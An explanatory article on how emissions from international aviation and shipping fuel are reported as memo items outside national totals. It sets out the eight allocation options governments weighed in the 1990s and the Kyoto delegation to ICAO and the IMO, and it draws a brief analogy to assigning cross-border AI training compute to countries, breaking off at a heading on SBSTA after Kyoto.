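# International aviation and shipping fuel in emissions accounting, and the lesson for AI compute that crosses borders

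## What is bunker fuel, and how is it reported?

Bunker fuel is fuel supplied to ships or aircraft for international journeys. The name comes from the coal bunkers of steamships, and it now covers jet kerosene as well as the heavy oil and diesel that ships burn. Governments report the emissions from this fuel under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty that underlies later climate agreements, but the treaty's accounting rules exclude them from every country's emissions total. Two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), were given the task of limiting them instead. This arrangement dates from the 1990s and reflects a general difficulty, which is that limits apply country by country while the activity takes place between countries or over water that belongs to none. Limits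 on the computing power used to train AI models would face a similar difficulty, because a single training run can use data centres in more than one country.

### Inventories, totals and memo items

A national inventory is a country's yearly account of its greenhouse gas emissions. Compilers everywhere use a manual by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science; its main edition dates from 2006. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), the manual's chapter on what an inventory should contain, states that an inventory covers the emissions and removals that take place within a country's borders and in the offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Their sum is the national total, which governments normally use to judge whether a country has met its target.

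Counting emissions by territory works well for a power station but less well for things that move or leak across borders, so the chapter adds special rules. Emissions from a lorry count for the country where the driver bought the fuel, wherever the lorry then goes. Leaks from a pipeline count for the country where the leak occurs. If CO2 stored underground seeps out across a border, it still counts for the country where the operator injected it. These rules are somewhat arbitrary, but each adds the emissions to some country's total.

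Compilers calculate emissions from fuel for international ships and aircraft but leave them out of the national total. They report these emissions separately, as a "memo item", so that the world's accounts stay complete. They treat fuel for military operations under the UN Charter the same way. The parties to the convention considered eight ways of assigning bunker emissions to countries but have agreed on none of them. According to training material from the GHG Institute, which teaches inventory methods, the compiler subtracts fuel delivered to international bunkers from the country's fuel supply, calculates emissions from the remainder, and reports bunker emissions in a separate table.

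No state has territory on the high seas, but that cannot be the whole reason national totals exclude bunker emissions, because those totals include emissions from fishing there. A trawler's emissions count toward the total of the country that delivered its fuel, however far out it fishes. A container ship may burn the same oil in the same stretch of ocean, but its emissions count toward no country's total if it is sailing from one country to another.

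The UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains that industrialised countries' commitments under the convention and its 1997 Kyoto Protocol do not cover these emissions, because they are excluded from national totals.

### Where a journey starts and ends

How fuel is reported then depends on whether the journey is international. *Mobile Combustion* (Waldron, Harnisch and colleagues, 2006), the transport chapter of the same IPCC manual, classifies each leg of a journey separately. A leg is international if it departs from one country and arrives in another, and domestic if it departs and arrives in the same country. The nationality of the airline and the flag of the ship (the country where it is registered) do not affect the classification.

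Suppose an airliner fills its tanks in Frankfurt and burns 50 tonnes of kerosene on the way to Chicago. The IPCC's default value for jet kerosene is 71,500 kilograms of CO2 for each terajoule of energy in the fuel. A tonne of kerosene holds about 0.044 terajoules, so burning it gives off about 3.15 tonnes of CO2. (The gas weighs more than the fuel because each carbon atom takes up two oxygen atoms from the air.) For the whole flight:

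50 tonnes of fuel × 3.15 = 157.5, or about 158 tonnes of CO2

Germany supplied the fuel, so the German inventory lists the 158 tonnes as a memo item under international aviation. They count toward neither the German nor the American national total. The airline's nationality does not affect how the emissions are reported.

If the same aircraft burns the same 50 tonnes of fuel between two American airports, all 158 tonnes of CO2 count towards the US national total, along with emissions from American cars and power stations. The length of the flight doesn't matter. Waldron and colleagues give San Francisco to Honolulu as an example of a domestic flight, although nearly all of it is over the Pacific, whereas the short flight from Frankfurt to Zurich is international. A traveller who flies from Frankfurt to Honolulu with a change in Chicago takes an international flight and then a domestic one,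 and only the fuel for the domestic flight counts towards a national total.

Earlier IPCC guidance required compilers to find out whether passengers or freight had got on or off at an intermediate airport in the same country. Most flight records do not show this, because airlines and airports log each take-off and landing without noting the purpose of the stop. Waldron and colleagues dropped the requirement, expecting the simpler rule to reduce uncertainty and leave the estimates almost unchanged. A country with explicit data may still disregard a stop made only to refuel or fix a fault, and treat the whole trip to a foreign destination as international.

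The rule is hard to apply because national energy statistics often don't separate fuel for domestic journeys from fuel for international ones. Many compilers use tax records instead. Most countries tax fuel for domestic use and exempt bunkers, so the tax status of a delivery roughly indicates which kind of journey the fuel was for. Better methods exist for aviation. A compiler can count landings and take-offs by aircraft type, use the origin and destination of every flight, or simulate each flight's fuel burn along its actual path. Each successive method separates domestic from international traffic more accurately but costs more.

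For shipping, Waldron and colleagues estimate that the default carbon emission factor is uncertain by about 1.5% for diesel and 3% for residual oil, the heavy fuel left over from refining. The quantity of fuel used is less certain. With complete survey data the error may be as low as 5% either way, but with incomplete surveys it may reach 50%, and much of it comes from the difficulty of telling domestic fuel from international. Misclassifying fuel changes a country's reported emissions, because the national total includes only domestic fuel. If a military's marine fuel cannot be split between the two, the chapter's default is to count all of it as domestic.

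### How large the emissions are

Aviation emitted about 920 million tonnes of CO2 in 2019, according to an estimate based on transponder signals and airline schedules for some 36 million flights. International flights emitted 614 million tonnes of this, or two-thirds. Other estimates of the 2019 total range from 785 million to a little over a billion tonnes, so the international figure could easily be off by a tenth.

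Aviation as a whole has contributed about 2.4% of human CO2 emissions in recent years. Its share of warming to date is higher, at about 4%, because its nitrogen oxides and condensation trails also affect the climate. The 614 million tonnes from international aviation equal about 1.6% of the 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 that the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects for this year. This percentage is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because one figure is from before the pandemic and the other is from after it. *2024 Aviation Emissions* (2025), from the airline trade association IATA, reports that the sector's total emissions were still rising in 2024, even though fuller aircraft had made each flight more efficient.

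Shipping is larger, at around 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Xinhua news agency. *Why the UN's Shipping Agency Must Adopt Its Climate Agreement* (Leppert, 2026), an opinion article, puts the share at 2–3%, or about one billion tonnes a year. Part of the spread comes from whether the share is of CO2 or of all greenhouse gases. One billion tonnes is 2.6% of this year's projected fossil CO2. Climate TRACE (2026), an independent group that tracks emissions source by source, estimated all greenhouse gas emissions at 29.7 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent for the first half of 2026. If the second half matches, one billion tonnes is about 1.7% of the year's total. The 3% figure therefore looks high as a share of all greenhouse gases, though reasonable as a share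 of CO2.

Both shipping figures cover the whole sector, including coastal voyages, so the international part is somewhat smaller. Together, international aviation and shipping emit perhaps 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, nearly 4% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions.

The Global Carbon Budget projects that emissions from international aviation and international shipping will each fall by 1% in 2026, and attributes the aviation decline partly to reduced activity in the Middle East. Climate TRACE had already found a decline in shipping emissions in the first half of the year, and considered the closure of the Strait of Hormuz the likely cause.

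### Who reports, and who does not

The convention lists industrialised countries in its Annex I, and these countries must submit an inventory every year. Developing countries have had lighter duties, and many have seldom or never reported.

Even Annex I countries, which had the stricter reporting duty, reported bunker fuel poorly at first. In 1999 the UNFCCC's technical advisory body, SBSTA, affirmed that they needed to improve the quality of their bunker data. A few years later, the Danish EPA's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* found that only 16 of 32 Annex I parties had reported CO2 from international aviation for every year from 1990 to 1999, and only 12 had done so for domestic aviation. Around a third of the CO2 from international aviation in 1999 came from fuel sold in developing countries, none of which were reporting aviation emissions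 at the time.

Twenty years later, the industrialised countries had largely caught up, but the others had not. For 2019, 45 countries reported aviation emissions to the UNFCCC, 43 of them in Annex I. They reported a total of 604 million tonnes of CO2 from domestic and international flights. The flight data described above, which assign each flight to its country of departure, give 911 million tonnes for all parties to the convention. By that comparison, the reports miss about a third of the emissions.

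The actual reporting gap is probably larger than the difference between the reported and estimated totals. According to the flight data, departures from developing countries produced 417 million tonnes, or 46% of the 911 million, and nearly all of those countries had reported nothing for that year. The difference between the totals is smaller only because the countries that do report give figures that are, on average, 18% higher than the flight data show for them. This is probably because the flight data leave out helicopters and some private flying, which national fuel statistics include, so the independent estimate is itself a little low.

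China, the United Arab Emirates, India, Thailand and Brazil had not reported their aviation emissions for 2019, when flights from the five countries produced 24% of the world's aviation CO2. Flights from China alone produced 14%. About 45 countries have never submitted a complete account of their aviation emissions, and another 95 last did so before 2016.

These gaps include both domestic and international flights. A missing domestic flight makes the national total incomplete, while a missing international flight affects only a memo item. No target under the convention depends on that item, so a government arguably has little reason to spend money on getting it right.

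The transparency rules under the 2015 Paris Agreement apply to all parties, whereas the older reporting guidelines applied to Annex I parties. The first reports under the new rules were due at the end of 2024. The treatment of bunker fuel has not changed. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's summary, countries should calculate emissions from international aviation and shipping as part of their inventories, but exclude them from the national totals and report them separately. In UN drafting, "should" normally marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks an obligation. Because the rules now cover all parties, more countries may fill in the memo item in the coming years, but this would not change the national totals.

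### Training compute and the need for an assignment rule

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computer chips perform to produce an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the number of FLOP, set either for each training run or as a total for a country or a developer. A cap on national totals would need an assignment rule to determine which country's total includes a given amount of compute. If a company based in one country trains a model on rented chips in another, the operations could count where the chips are or where the company is based. If each government assigns them to the other, they enter neither total, like the 158 tonnes of CO2 between Frankfurt and Chicago. A limit on single runs could also fail when a run is divided between countries. If the limit is 6 × 10^25 FLOP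 and a run of 10^26 is split evenly between two countries, each regulator sees 5 × 10^25 and has no reason to object unless somebody adds the halves together. This is an inference from the definitions, and the analogy with fuel is imperfect because chips in a data centre, unlike an aircraft, stay in one country while they operate.

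## Which country could the emissions be assigned to?

Governments had a list of possible assignment rules before the first conference under the climate convention met. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which negotiated the convention, had asked its interim secretariat for one. The resulting paper, *Allocation and control of emissions from bunker fuels* (1994), contains six options and criteria for judging them: whether a country could control the emissions assigned to it, whether reliable data would exist, and whether bunker fuel should be treated like other fuel, whose emissions count for the country responsible for the economic activity. The secretariat warned that the choice was in large part political and economic. It suggested that governments could list bunker emissions separately for the time being and settle the permanent rule later, although it expected separate listing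 to give them little incentive to cut emissions. Governments still use this temporary arrangement, now called the memo item.

SBSTA then asked for more detail. UNFCCC (1996), a secretariat paper from June of that year that also covers electricity sold across borders, describes eight options and discusses them separately for aviation and shipping. It marks four of them with asterisks as "less practical because of data requirements or inadequate global coverage".

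### One voyage under eight rules

A ship owned in Greece and registered in Liberia carries a German firm's goods from China to the Netherlands. It took on its fuel in Singapore during an earlier trip. This is ordinary practice, because fuel can make up more than half of a ship's operating costs, prices differ from port to port, and ships have large tanks. On the voyage it burns 2,000 tonnes of fuel oil, each of which gives off 3.114 tonnes of CO2:

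2,000 tonnes of fuel × 3.114 = 6,228 tonnes of CO2

The table shows where these tonnes would go. For the proportional rule, it uses countries' shares of world CO2 emissions around 1990, which van Velzen and Wit compiled in *National allocation of international aviation and marine CO2-emissions* (2000), a study for the Dutch Civil Aviation Authority. For the national-space rule, it assumes the ship burns a tenth of its fuel in territorial waters, a guess for illustration only. The asterisks are the secretariat's.

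| Option | Whose total grows (tonnes of CO2) | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No assignment | Nobody's | 6,228 |
| 2. In proportion to national emissions | Every country's, including the United States (1,454), Germany (297), the Netherlands (49), Greece (25) and Switzerland (13) | 0 |
| 3. Country where the fuel is sold | Singapore (6,228) | 0 |
| 4. Nationality of the carrier, country of registration, or country of the operator | Greece, Liberia, or wherever the firm that runs the ship is based (6,228) | 0 |
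| 5.* Departure or destination of the vessel | China or the Netherlands (6,228), or both (3,114 each) | 0 |
| 6.* Departure or destination of the cargo | The same, with Germany in place of the Netherlands if the goods travel on to a German factory | 0 |
| 7.* Owner of the cargo | Germany (6,228) | 0 |
| 8.* National space | China, the Netherlands and coastal states on the way (about 623 together) | about 5,605 |

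Under the current rules, Singapore would list the 6,228 tonnes as a memo item because a supplier there sold the fuel. Moving that figure into Singapore's national total would be the smallest change to existing practice. In 1996 it would have achieved nothing in this case, because Singapore had not joined the convention. Liberia had not joined either. Greece, Germany and the Netherlands had joined, and as Annex I countries they were about to take on targets. A rule based on the ship's owner, the ship's destination or the cargo's owner would therefore have put the whole voyage under a limit.

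### Data, coverage and control

Leaving the emissions unassigned requires only a reliable global total. But the UNFCCC secretariat noted that ICAO and the IMO, which might help to control the emissions, are not parties to the convention. Governments would still have to decide who was ultimately responsible.

The proportional rule covers all the emissions and needs no data on individual ships or aircraft. The secretariat estimated that it would add about 2% to each country's emissions for aviation and another 2% for shipping. The secretariat thought the rule might encourage international measures, presumably because no government could do much about its share alone. It also expected distortions for landlocked countries and for small countries with large ports. The Danish EPA objected that a country's share would not depend on how much it flies. France, for example, would be assigned a small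 share however busy its airports are, because its mostly nuclear power stations keep its national emissions low.

Assigning emissions to the country of fuel sale has the best data behind it, and a precedent in the rule for lorries. The Danish EPA noted that it would also simplify inventory work, because compilers would no longer have to separate international fuel from domestic if both counted towards the same total. Its weakness is in controlling emissions. A government that taxes the fuel may lose the sale, since a ship can fill up elsewhere and an aircraft on a short route can carry enough for several legs (called tankering). The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee paper warned that fuel purchases might shift to countries outside any control scheme, with no overall reduction. If ships stopped refuelling in Rotterdam, for example, its fuel sales and the Dutch emissions total would fall,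 but the ships would emit as much as before. *Left on the High Seas* (Faber and Rensma, 2008), a report for WWF UK, says experience suggests that such a shift can happen very quickly.

For aviation, the secretariat saw some promise in assigning emissions to the airline's home country. Airlines record the fuel they take on, and the home government may be well placed to make them use less fuel worldwide, through standards or charges. However, a government that acted alone would put its own airlines at a disadvantage, and mergers and leasing were already weakening the link between airlines and countries.

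Shipping companies are harder to assign to a country. A ship's owner, the firms that own that company, the ship's registry, its manager and its crew may all be in different countries. The secretariat considered three versions of the carrier rule, which would assign emissions to the country where the ship is registered (the flag state), the operator's country, or the country of the company that owns the ship. Data would be fairly easy to get for registered ships, because the main treaty on pollution from ships requires them to log fuel deliveries and flag states already keep records to collect their fees. But flag states often have little responsibility for how the ships operate. The operator's country is far removed from both the data and the ship's finances. Only the owning company's country seemed to have any means of affecting emissions, and the secretariat expected even those means to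 be limited. It also doubted that emissions would be assigned in line with the benefits of shipping, since Greek and Norwegian ships mostly carry goods between other countries and seldom visit home.

The departure-or-destination rule ties emissions to places that can't move. It got an asterisk mainly because of the data it needs. Governments would have to share information on each journey and split fuel use between countries. That looked feasible for long trips but much harder for ships making many short stops, and no agreed method existed. The secretariat added that, for ships, the rule would not account for speed. This is a serious omission if the calculation uses only distance and ship type, because a ship that goes 25% faster can burn twice as much fuel, and an owner who slowed down would get no credit. Using measured fuel consumption would solve the problem. Faber and Rensma observed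 that most ships already log their fuel use, and that authorities can check port calls against harbour records.

They took the possibility of evasion more seriously. If only the last leg before a European port counts, a ship can shorten that leg by stopping just outside Europe. In their example, a container ship sailing from Shanghai to Antwerp emits about 12,000 tonnes of CO2, which would cost $360,000 at a carbon price of $30 a tonne. An extra stop that cuts the counted emissions by 80% saves $288,000, while a day of the ship's time costs between $150,000 and $300,000. The stop can therefore pay for itself if it takes about a day. At $10 a tonne, it saves only $96,000 and does not pay for itself. On the smaller voyage from China to the Netherlands, the stop would save about $149,000 at $30 a tonne, so it would barely break even for a ship whose time costs $150,000 a day.

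A stricter definition of the journey could prevent some of this. For a large tanker, Faber and Rensma suggested starting the count at the last port where the ship loaded or unloaded at least half its cargo, because transferring that much oil would probably take more than a day. Tankers that pass their cargo to smaller ships at sea would need special rules.

Assigning emissions by cargo or passengers instead of by vessel requires much more record-keeping. Compilers would have to match statistics on destinations to fuel use, and in 1996 they had no system for doing so. A container ship carries goods for many customers to several ports, so someone would have to divide its emissions on each leg among all the consignments. The end of a journey can also be unclear. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee paper gave the example of goods bound for a landlocked country, which must be unloaded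 somewhere else. Assigning emissions to the cargo's owner would also mean identifying the owner, who may change while the ship is at sea. If the German firm sells its goods to a French one halfway across the Indian Ocean, someone must decide whether to assign the 6,228 tonnes to France.

The Danish EPA nevertheless considered this option probably the closest to the "polluter pays" principle, because it is based on who wanted the journey made rather than on who the carrier was. It conceded that the principle doesn't settle which country should be assigned the emissions, because a flight benefits the countries at both ends, the airline's country and the countries the passengers come from.

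Inventories are normally based on territory, so the national-space rule has the strongest precedent. But it would leave out much of the fuel, which burns over or on international waters, and the secretariat did not regard the option as feasible for either sector. Countries would have difficulty controlling ships even close to shore. Faber and Rensma pointed to the right of innocent passage, under which ships may cross a country's territorial waters as long as they comply with global standards.

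### What each rule would add to national totals

Van Velzen and Wit calculated the effect of the eight options on 23 countries, all industrialised except Brazil. For aviation, they used a model of about 19,000 routes between cities in 1992 and estimated that international flights worldwide emitted 243 million tonnes of CO2. The table shows how much each rule would assign to selected countries, as a percentage of their national emissions. It omits the rule based on where passengers and cargo depart or arrive, whose results are close to those of the equivalent rule for aircraft.

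| Country | In proportion to national emissions | Country of fuel sale | Airline's nationality | Aircraft's departure and destination | Origin of passenger or owner of cargo | National airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.1 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Netherlands | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Spain | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
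| Greece | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Canada | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| United States | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Former Soviet Union | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Switzerland has the most at stake relative to its size. It has busy airports, a large airline and low domestic emissions, so the airline rule would have raised its total by a tenth. The former Soviet Union would have received 36 million tonnes under the proportional rule, because its factories and power stations emitted so much, but less than 2 million under the fuel sale rule. Canada does worst under the airspace rule, as expected for a large country under many flight paths. That rule would have left about 53% of the emissions unassigned to any country.

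Some of these results depend on rough substitutes for missing data. Van Velzen and Wit assumed that airlines buy all the fuel for a flight where it begins. Since most aircraft that fly out also fly back, this almost guarantees that fuel sale and departure-and-destination give the same answer, so the agreement between those columns is weak evidence that the choice between the two rules doesn't matter. For the airline rule, they used the weight each country's airlines carried and the distance they carried it. They had no usable figures on where passengers and cargo owners came from, so they used gross national product instead. Japan's 3.3% therefore reflects the size of its economy in 1992 more than the travel habits of the Japanese.

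The fuel statistics were no better. In them, fuel sold for international flights in the former Soviet Union produced 41 million tonnes of CO2 in 1990, whereas the model's estimate for 1992 was 1.8 million. For the United States, the figure was 19.5 million tonnes in the statistics and 44.2 million in the model. Van Velzen and Wit were somewhat reassured by the totals for all 23 countries, which were 153 and 155 million tonnes, but these agree only because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. A rule that assigned emissions by fuel sale would have had to use each country's figure, and in these two cases nobody could say how much of the fuel was for international flights.

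For shipping, van Velzen and Wit could compare only the proportional rule with fuel sale, using a world total of 366 million tonnes for 1990. The differences between countries are much larger than in aviation. Fuel sale would have assigned the Netherlands 33 million tonnes, or 19.8% of its national emissions, compared with 2.9 million under the proportional rule. It would have added 10.8% to Belgium's emissions and 9.1% to Greece's. All three countries have large refineries near major ports and shipping routes. Germany's economy is several times the size of the Dutch one, but fuel sale would have added only 0.7% to its emissions, and nothing to those of landlocked Switzerland and Austria. The United States would have received the most, 88 million tonnes, but this was only 1.8% of its emissions and close to its proportional share.

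More recently, Selin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result with better data on where ships go. *Mitigation of CO2 emissions from international shipping through national allocation* compares five allocation rules based on the location of ships and of firms in the industry. Under each rule, ten countries would receive a clear majority of the emissions, but which ten depends on the rule. A small group of governments could take responsibility for most of the sector's emissions, but they would first have to agree on which governments belong to the group.

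### Why countries prefer different rules

Any rule that counts emissions at the port or airport disadvantages hub states. The Danish EPA made this point about countries with large international airports, where many passengers only change planes. The Netherlands has this problem with cargo as well as passengers, because much of the cargo landed at its ports belongs to customers elsewhere. Assigning emissions to the cargo's owner would move the 6,228 tonnes in the example from the Netherlands to Germany. A Dutch government might also prefer a rule that followed passengers to their final destination and ignored changes of plane. Van Velzen and Wit's calculation could not show this benefit because it treated each flight separately.

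Countries that receive many tourists on foreign airlines have a different interest. Spain would have had to account for 6.6 million tonnes from aviation under the fuel-sale rule but 4.6 million under the airline rule, because foreign charter companies flew in so many of its visitors. When Denmark surveyed EU governments in December 2002, Spain ranked the airline rule first. The European Commission preferred fuel sale for aviation, and departure or destination for ships. These views were preliminary, and most of the governments that answered did not rank the four main rules, but the Danish EPA found that the few stated preferences differed widely.

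Assigning emissions to the country where a ship is registered would make flag states responsible for very large amounts. In 1995 Panama registered 15% of the world's cargo fleet by carrying capacity and Liberia 13.5%, according to the UNFCCC secretariat. If emissions are proportional to capacity, which is only roughly true, Panama's share comes to about 55 million tonnes of CO2 a year and Liberia's to about 49 million. Neither country could do much to reduce these emissions, because a flag state that imposed strict limits would probably lose the ships, and their registration fees, to another flag.

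Shipowning countries have a similar reason to object to a rule based on ownership. In 1992, Greek companies owned 14.8% of the fleet's capacity and Norwegian companies 7.9%. On the same rough assumption, an ownership rule would have added 54 million tonnes to Greece's total, equal to about two-thirds of its national emissions in 1990, and 29 million tonnes to Norway's, equal to about four-fifths.

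Norway set out its position in UNFCCC (1999), a collection of governments' submissions. It wanted bunker emissions to enter national totals in the long run, and favoured sharing each journey's emissions between the countries of departure and arrival. It saw no need to consider the carrier rule further. It argued that companies often had owners in several countries, most Norwegian ships sailed under foreign flags, the fuel data were too poor, and both ownership and registration could change quickly. These objections are sound, and the secretariat had raised several of them in 1996, but they also ruled out the option that would have burdened Norway most.

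Importing countries have reason to oppose a rule based on destination, which would assign them the emissions from the ships that bring their goods. A fuel-sale rule would shift much of that burden to Singapore, and a registration rule would shift much of it to Panama. Exporters such as China would rather assign all the emissions to the destination country than split them equally with it. Most of the burden of a destination rule would fall on richer countries, which received 57.9% of the world's seaborne cargo in 2006, according to a UN count that Faber and Rensma cite.

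Developing countries have a further reason to care which rule applies, because the convention's principle of differentiated responsibilities requires richer countries to do more. Faber and Rensma compared possible bases for assigning emissions and found that national income accounts for about 15% of the variation in the size of countries' registered fleets, 30% in the fleets they own, and 75% in the value of their trade. Assigning emissions by registration would therefore fit this principle poorly. Nine of the ten largest registries in 2007 were outside Annex I, although owners in Annex I countries controlled two-thirds of the world's ships. For aviation, the Danish EPA questioned the fairness of rules based on fuel sale or on departure and destination, because they would assign more than a third of emissions to developing countries, where many of the passengers may be visitors from richer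 ones.

Studies disagree about whether to assign shipping emissions to shipowners' countries. Selin and colleagues concluded that doing so under the UNFCCC best met their criteria of effectiveness and equity. Faber and Rensma had earlier rejected the rule as unworkable because investor partnerships own many ships and can move to another country at little cost. The two judgements are partly compatible, since owners are now concentrated in rich countries and the rule would be fair at first. But a calculation based on present owners cannot show where ownership would move once it carried a cost. Faber and Rensma have the better argument on that point, unless governments could agree to define owners as the people behind holding companies. They preferred to assign emissions by route, despite the risk of evasion. The EU later based its rules on ports of departure and arrival.

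### The options that SBSTA kept

The Danish EPA lists eight questions that SBSTA had in mind when it took up the paper in 1996. Four were whether a government could control the emissions assigned to it, whether the data would be precise enough, whether the polluter would pay, and whether the method was fair. The others were whether the method covered all international emissions, whether it covered all greenhouse gases, whether it should apply to both sectors, and whether it allowed projections. No option does well on all eight. Assigning emissions by where fuel is sold relies on good data but gives governments poor control over the emissions. Assigning them to the cargo's owner comes closest to making the polluter pay, but almost no data were available to do it.

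At its fourth session, in December 1996, SBSTA narrowed the list to five options for further study: no assignment (option 1), country of fuel sale (3), the carrier rule in its three versions (4), departure or destination of the vessel (5), and departure or destination of passengers or cargo (6). This differed from the secretariat's sorting in June, because SBSTA dropped the proportional rule, which had no asterisk, and kept two options that had one. Faber and Rensma explain that the proportional rule was unfair and would have made landlocked countries responsible for ships they could not control. Assignment to the cargo's owner needed too much data, and the national-space rule left emissions on the high seas unassigned.

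The four remaining assignment rules would still assign the emissions to different countries. In the example, these could be Singapore, Greece, Liberia, China or the Netherlands, and possibly Germany. SBSTA's condition for leaving the emissions unassigned was that governments should recognise the international community's responsibility for dealing with them. Leaving them unassigned was the only listed option that could continue without further agreement.

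## Why were ICAO and the IMO given the task?

### From Berlin to Kyoto

The parties to the climate convention took up bunker fuel at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. The committee that had negotiated the convention recommended this, according to a United Nations record of its work. The conference passed the matter to SBSTA and to the body that oversees how countries carry out the convention. The decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its First Session* (1995), asked them to address the "allocation and control" of bunker emissions, take account of work at ICAO and the IMO, and report to the second conference. At this point the climate bodies were responsible for deciding both whose emissions these were and how to limit them.

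When SBSTA cut the eight assignment options to five in December 1996, it also noted that ICAO and the IMO had a role in controlling the emissions and that governments could work through them. By the summer of 1997, SBSTA was calling on governments to do so, according to the UNFCCC's session-by-session record, *Chronological development under the SBSTA*.

Governments were by then negotiating the Kyoto Protocol. New Zealand and the EU proposed text naming both agencies, and Switzerland proposed text naming ICAO. The EU and Switzerland also wanted the option of taxing fuel, and a version the EU supported in autumn 1997 referred to introducing a tax on aviation fuel. At Kyoto in December, the passage disappeared from one draft and came back in a later one, without the tax, as part of a compromise. It was now a separate paragraph that used the binding verb "shall", whereas most other measures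 had become a list of examples. In the other part of the compromise, which Switzerland proposed, the conference urged SBSTA to keep working on how to include bunker emissions in countries' inventories.

UNFCCC (1998), the official record of the Kyoto conference, contains both parts. The paragraph on the agencies became Article 2.2 of the protocol, and the request to SBSTA went into a separate decision on methods. In that decision, the parties "recalled" that, under the IPCC's 1996 guidelines, countries should leave bunker emissions out of national totals and report them separately. They then "decided" that emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter "shall not" be included in those totals. The difference in wording suggests that they saw the bunker fuel exclusion as an existing inventory rule that SBSTA might yet change.

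The exclusion nevertheless kept most emissions from aviation and shipping out of the first binding national targets, set by the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol's list of sources includes "transport" and makes no exception for international journeys. But Article 5 required countries to estimate their emissions with the IPCC methods agreed at the conference, and those methods leave bunker fuel out of the national total.

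### What Article 2.2 requires

Under Article 2.2, Annex I countries "shall pursue limitation or reduction" of greenhouse gas emissions from aviation and marine bunker fuels, "working through" ICAO and the IMO respectively. *Multilateral Climate Efforts Beyond UNFCCC*, a 2011 paper from the American think tank C2ES, treats this as delegation, in which the climate regime directs that another forum handle part of the problem.

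Article 2.2 requires developed countries to pursue "limitation or reduction" of emissions from international aviation and shipping fuel, but not to achieve it. "Limitation" is also weaker than "reduction", because emissions can be limited and still grow. Article 3, which sets the national targets, is much more exact. It required the same countries to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, gave each country its own percentage, and called for demonstrable progress by 2005. Article 2.2 sets no amount or deadline, has no fallback if ICAO and the IMO do nothing, and leaves open whether a government may also act outside them.

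Developing countries have no duty under the article. The Berlin conference had ruled out new commitments for them before the negotiations began. ICAO and the IMO have no duty either, since neither is a party to the protocol.

This put the developed countries in an awkward position, because they had promised to seek limits through an organisation in which most members had made no such promise. Kyoto set targets for 38 countries, while ICAO had 187 member states in 2001, according to UNFCCC's *Emissions resulting from fuel used for international transportation* (2001).

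### Differentiated responsibilities and equal treatment

Under the climate convention, richer countries must do more, whereas ICAO and the IMO generally make the same rules for all carriers. Faber and Rensma considered this conflict the main reason for the deadlock over bunker fuel. The IMO sets stricter limits in some regions, for instance on sulphur, but they apply to every ship there. A flag state may also set stricter rules, but only for the ships it registers.

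Suppose that governments agreed on a charge of $30 per tonne of CO2 and, following the principle of differentiated responsibilities, applied it only to ships registered in developed countries. The ship in the earlier example, which is owned in Greece and registered in Liberia, emits 6,228 tonnes between China and the Netherlands and would pay nothing. A sister ship with the same owner, making the same voyage under the Greek flag, would owe:

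6,228 tonnes × $30 = $186,840

The owner can avoid the charge by registering the second ship in Liberia too. The ship would still carry the same goods on the same route and burn the same fuel.

Such a rule would have covered little of the fleet even before any ships changed flag. In 2007 Greece was the only Annex I country among the ten largest registries. Its registry had 55 million tonnes of carrying capacity, about 8% of the total for the ten, by the figures Faber and Rensma cite. Greek owners controlled 170 million tonnes, so at least two-thirds of their capacity was already under foreign flags. Faber and Rensma concluded that a rule based on flags would probably move emissions from one registry to another without reducing them.

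Airlines cannot change nationality so easily, because their rights to fly international routes usually depend on it. A charge on only developed countries' airlines would still put them at a competitive disadvantage, because it would apply to a German airline flying from Frankfurt to Singapore but not to a Singaporean airline flying the same route.

Applying the charge to everyone would solve both problems, but carriers from poor countries would then pay as much as carriers from rich ones. *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* (2009), a history by the Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment, describes how this divided both agencies. Developed countries wanted global measures to avoid distorting competition. Influential developing countries answered that developed countries were responsible for acting on climate change. Article 2.2 gave each side an argument, because it places the duty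 on developed countries alone but has them work through agencies whose rules apply to everyone.

Faber and Rensma saw two ways to reconcile the principles. The first is to differentiate by route, charging every ship that sails to a developed country, whatever its flag. The Greek and Liberian ships would both owe $186,840 on a voyage to the Netherlands and nothing on a voyage to Kenya. This would affect developing countries least, but ships could evade the charge by making an extra stop. The second is to charge all ships everywhere and spend the revenue mainly in developing countries. This would cover more emissions and be harder to evade, but it would raise the cost of those countries' imports. Careful design, such as exempting certain cargoes or smaller ships, could reduce this effect but not remove it. CORSIA, ICAO's later offsetting scheme, differentiates by route, while the IMO's draft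 Net-Zero Framework is closer to the second approach.

### SBSTA after Kyoto

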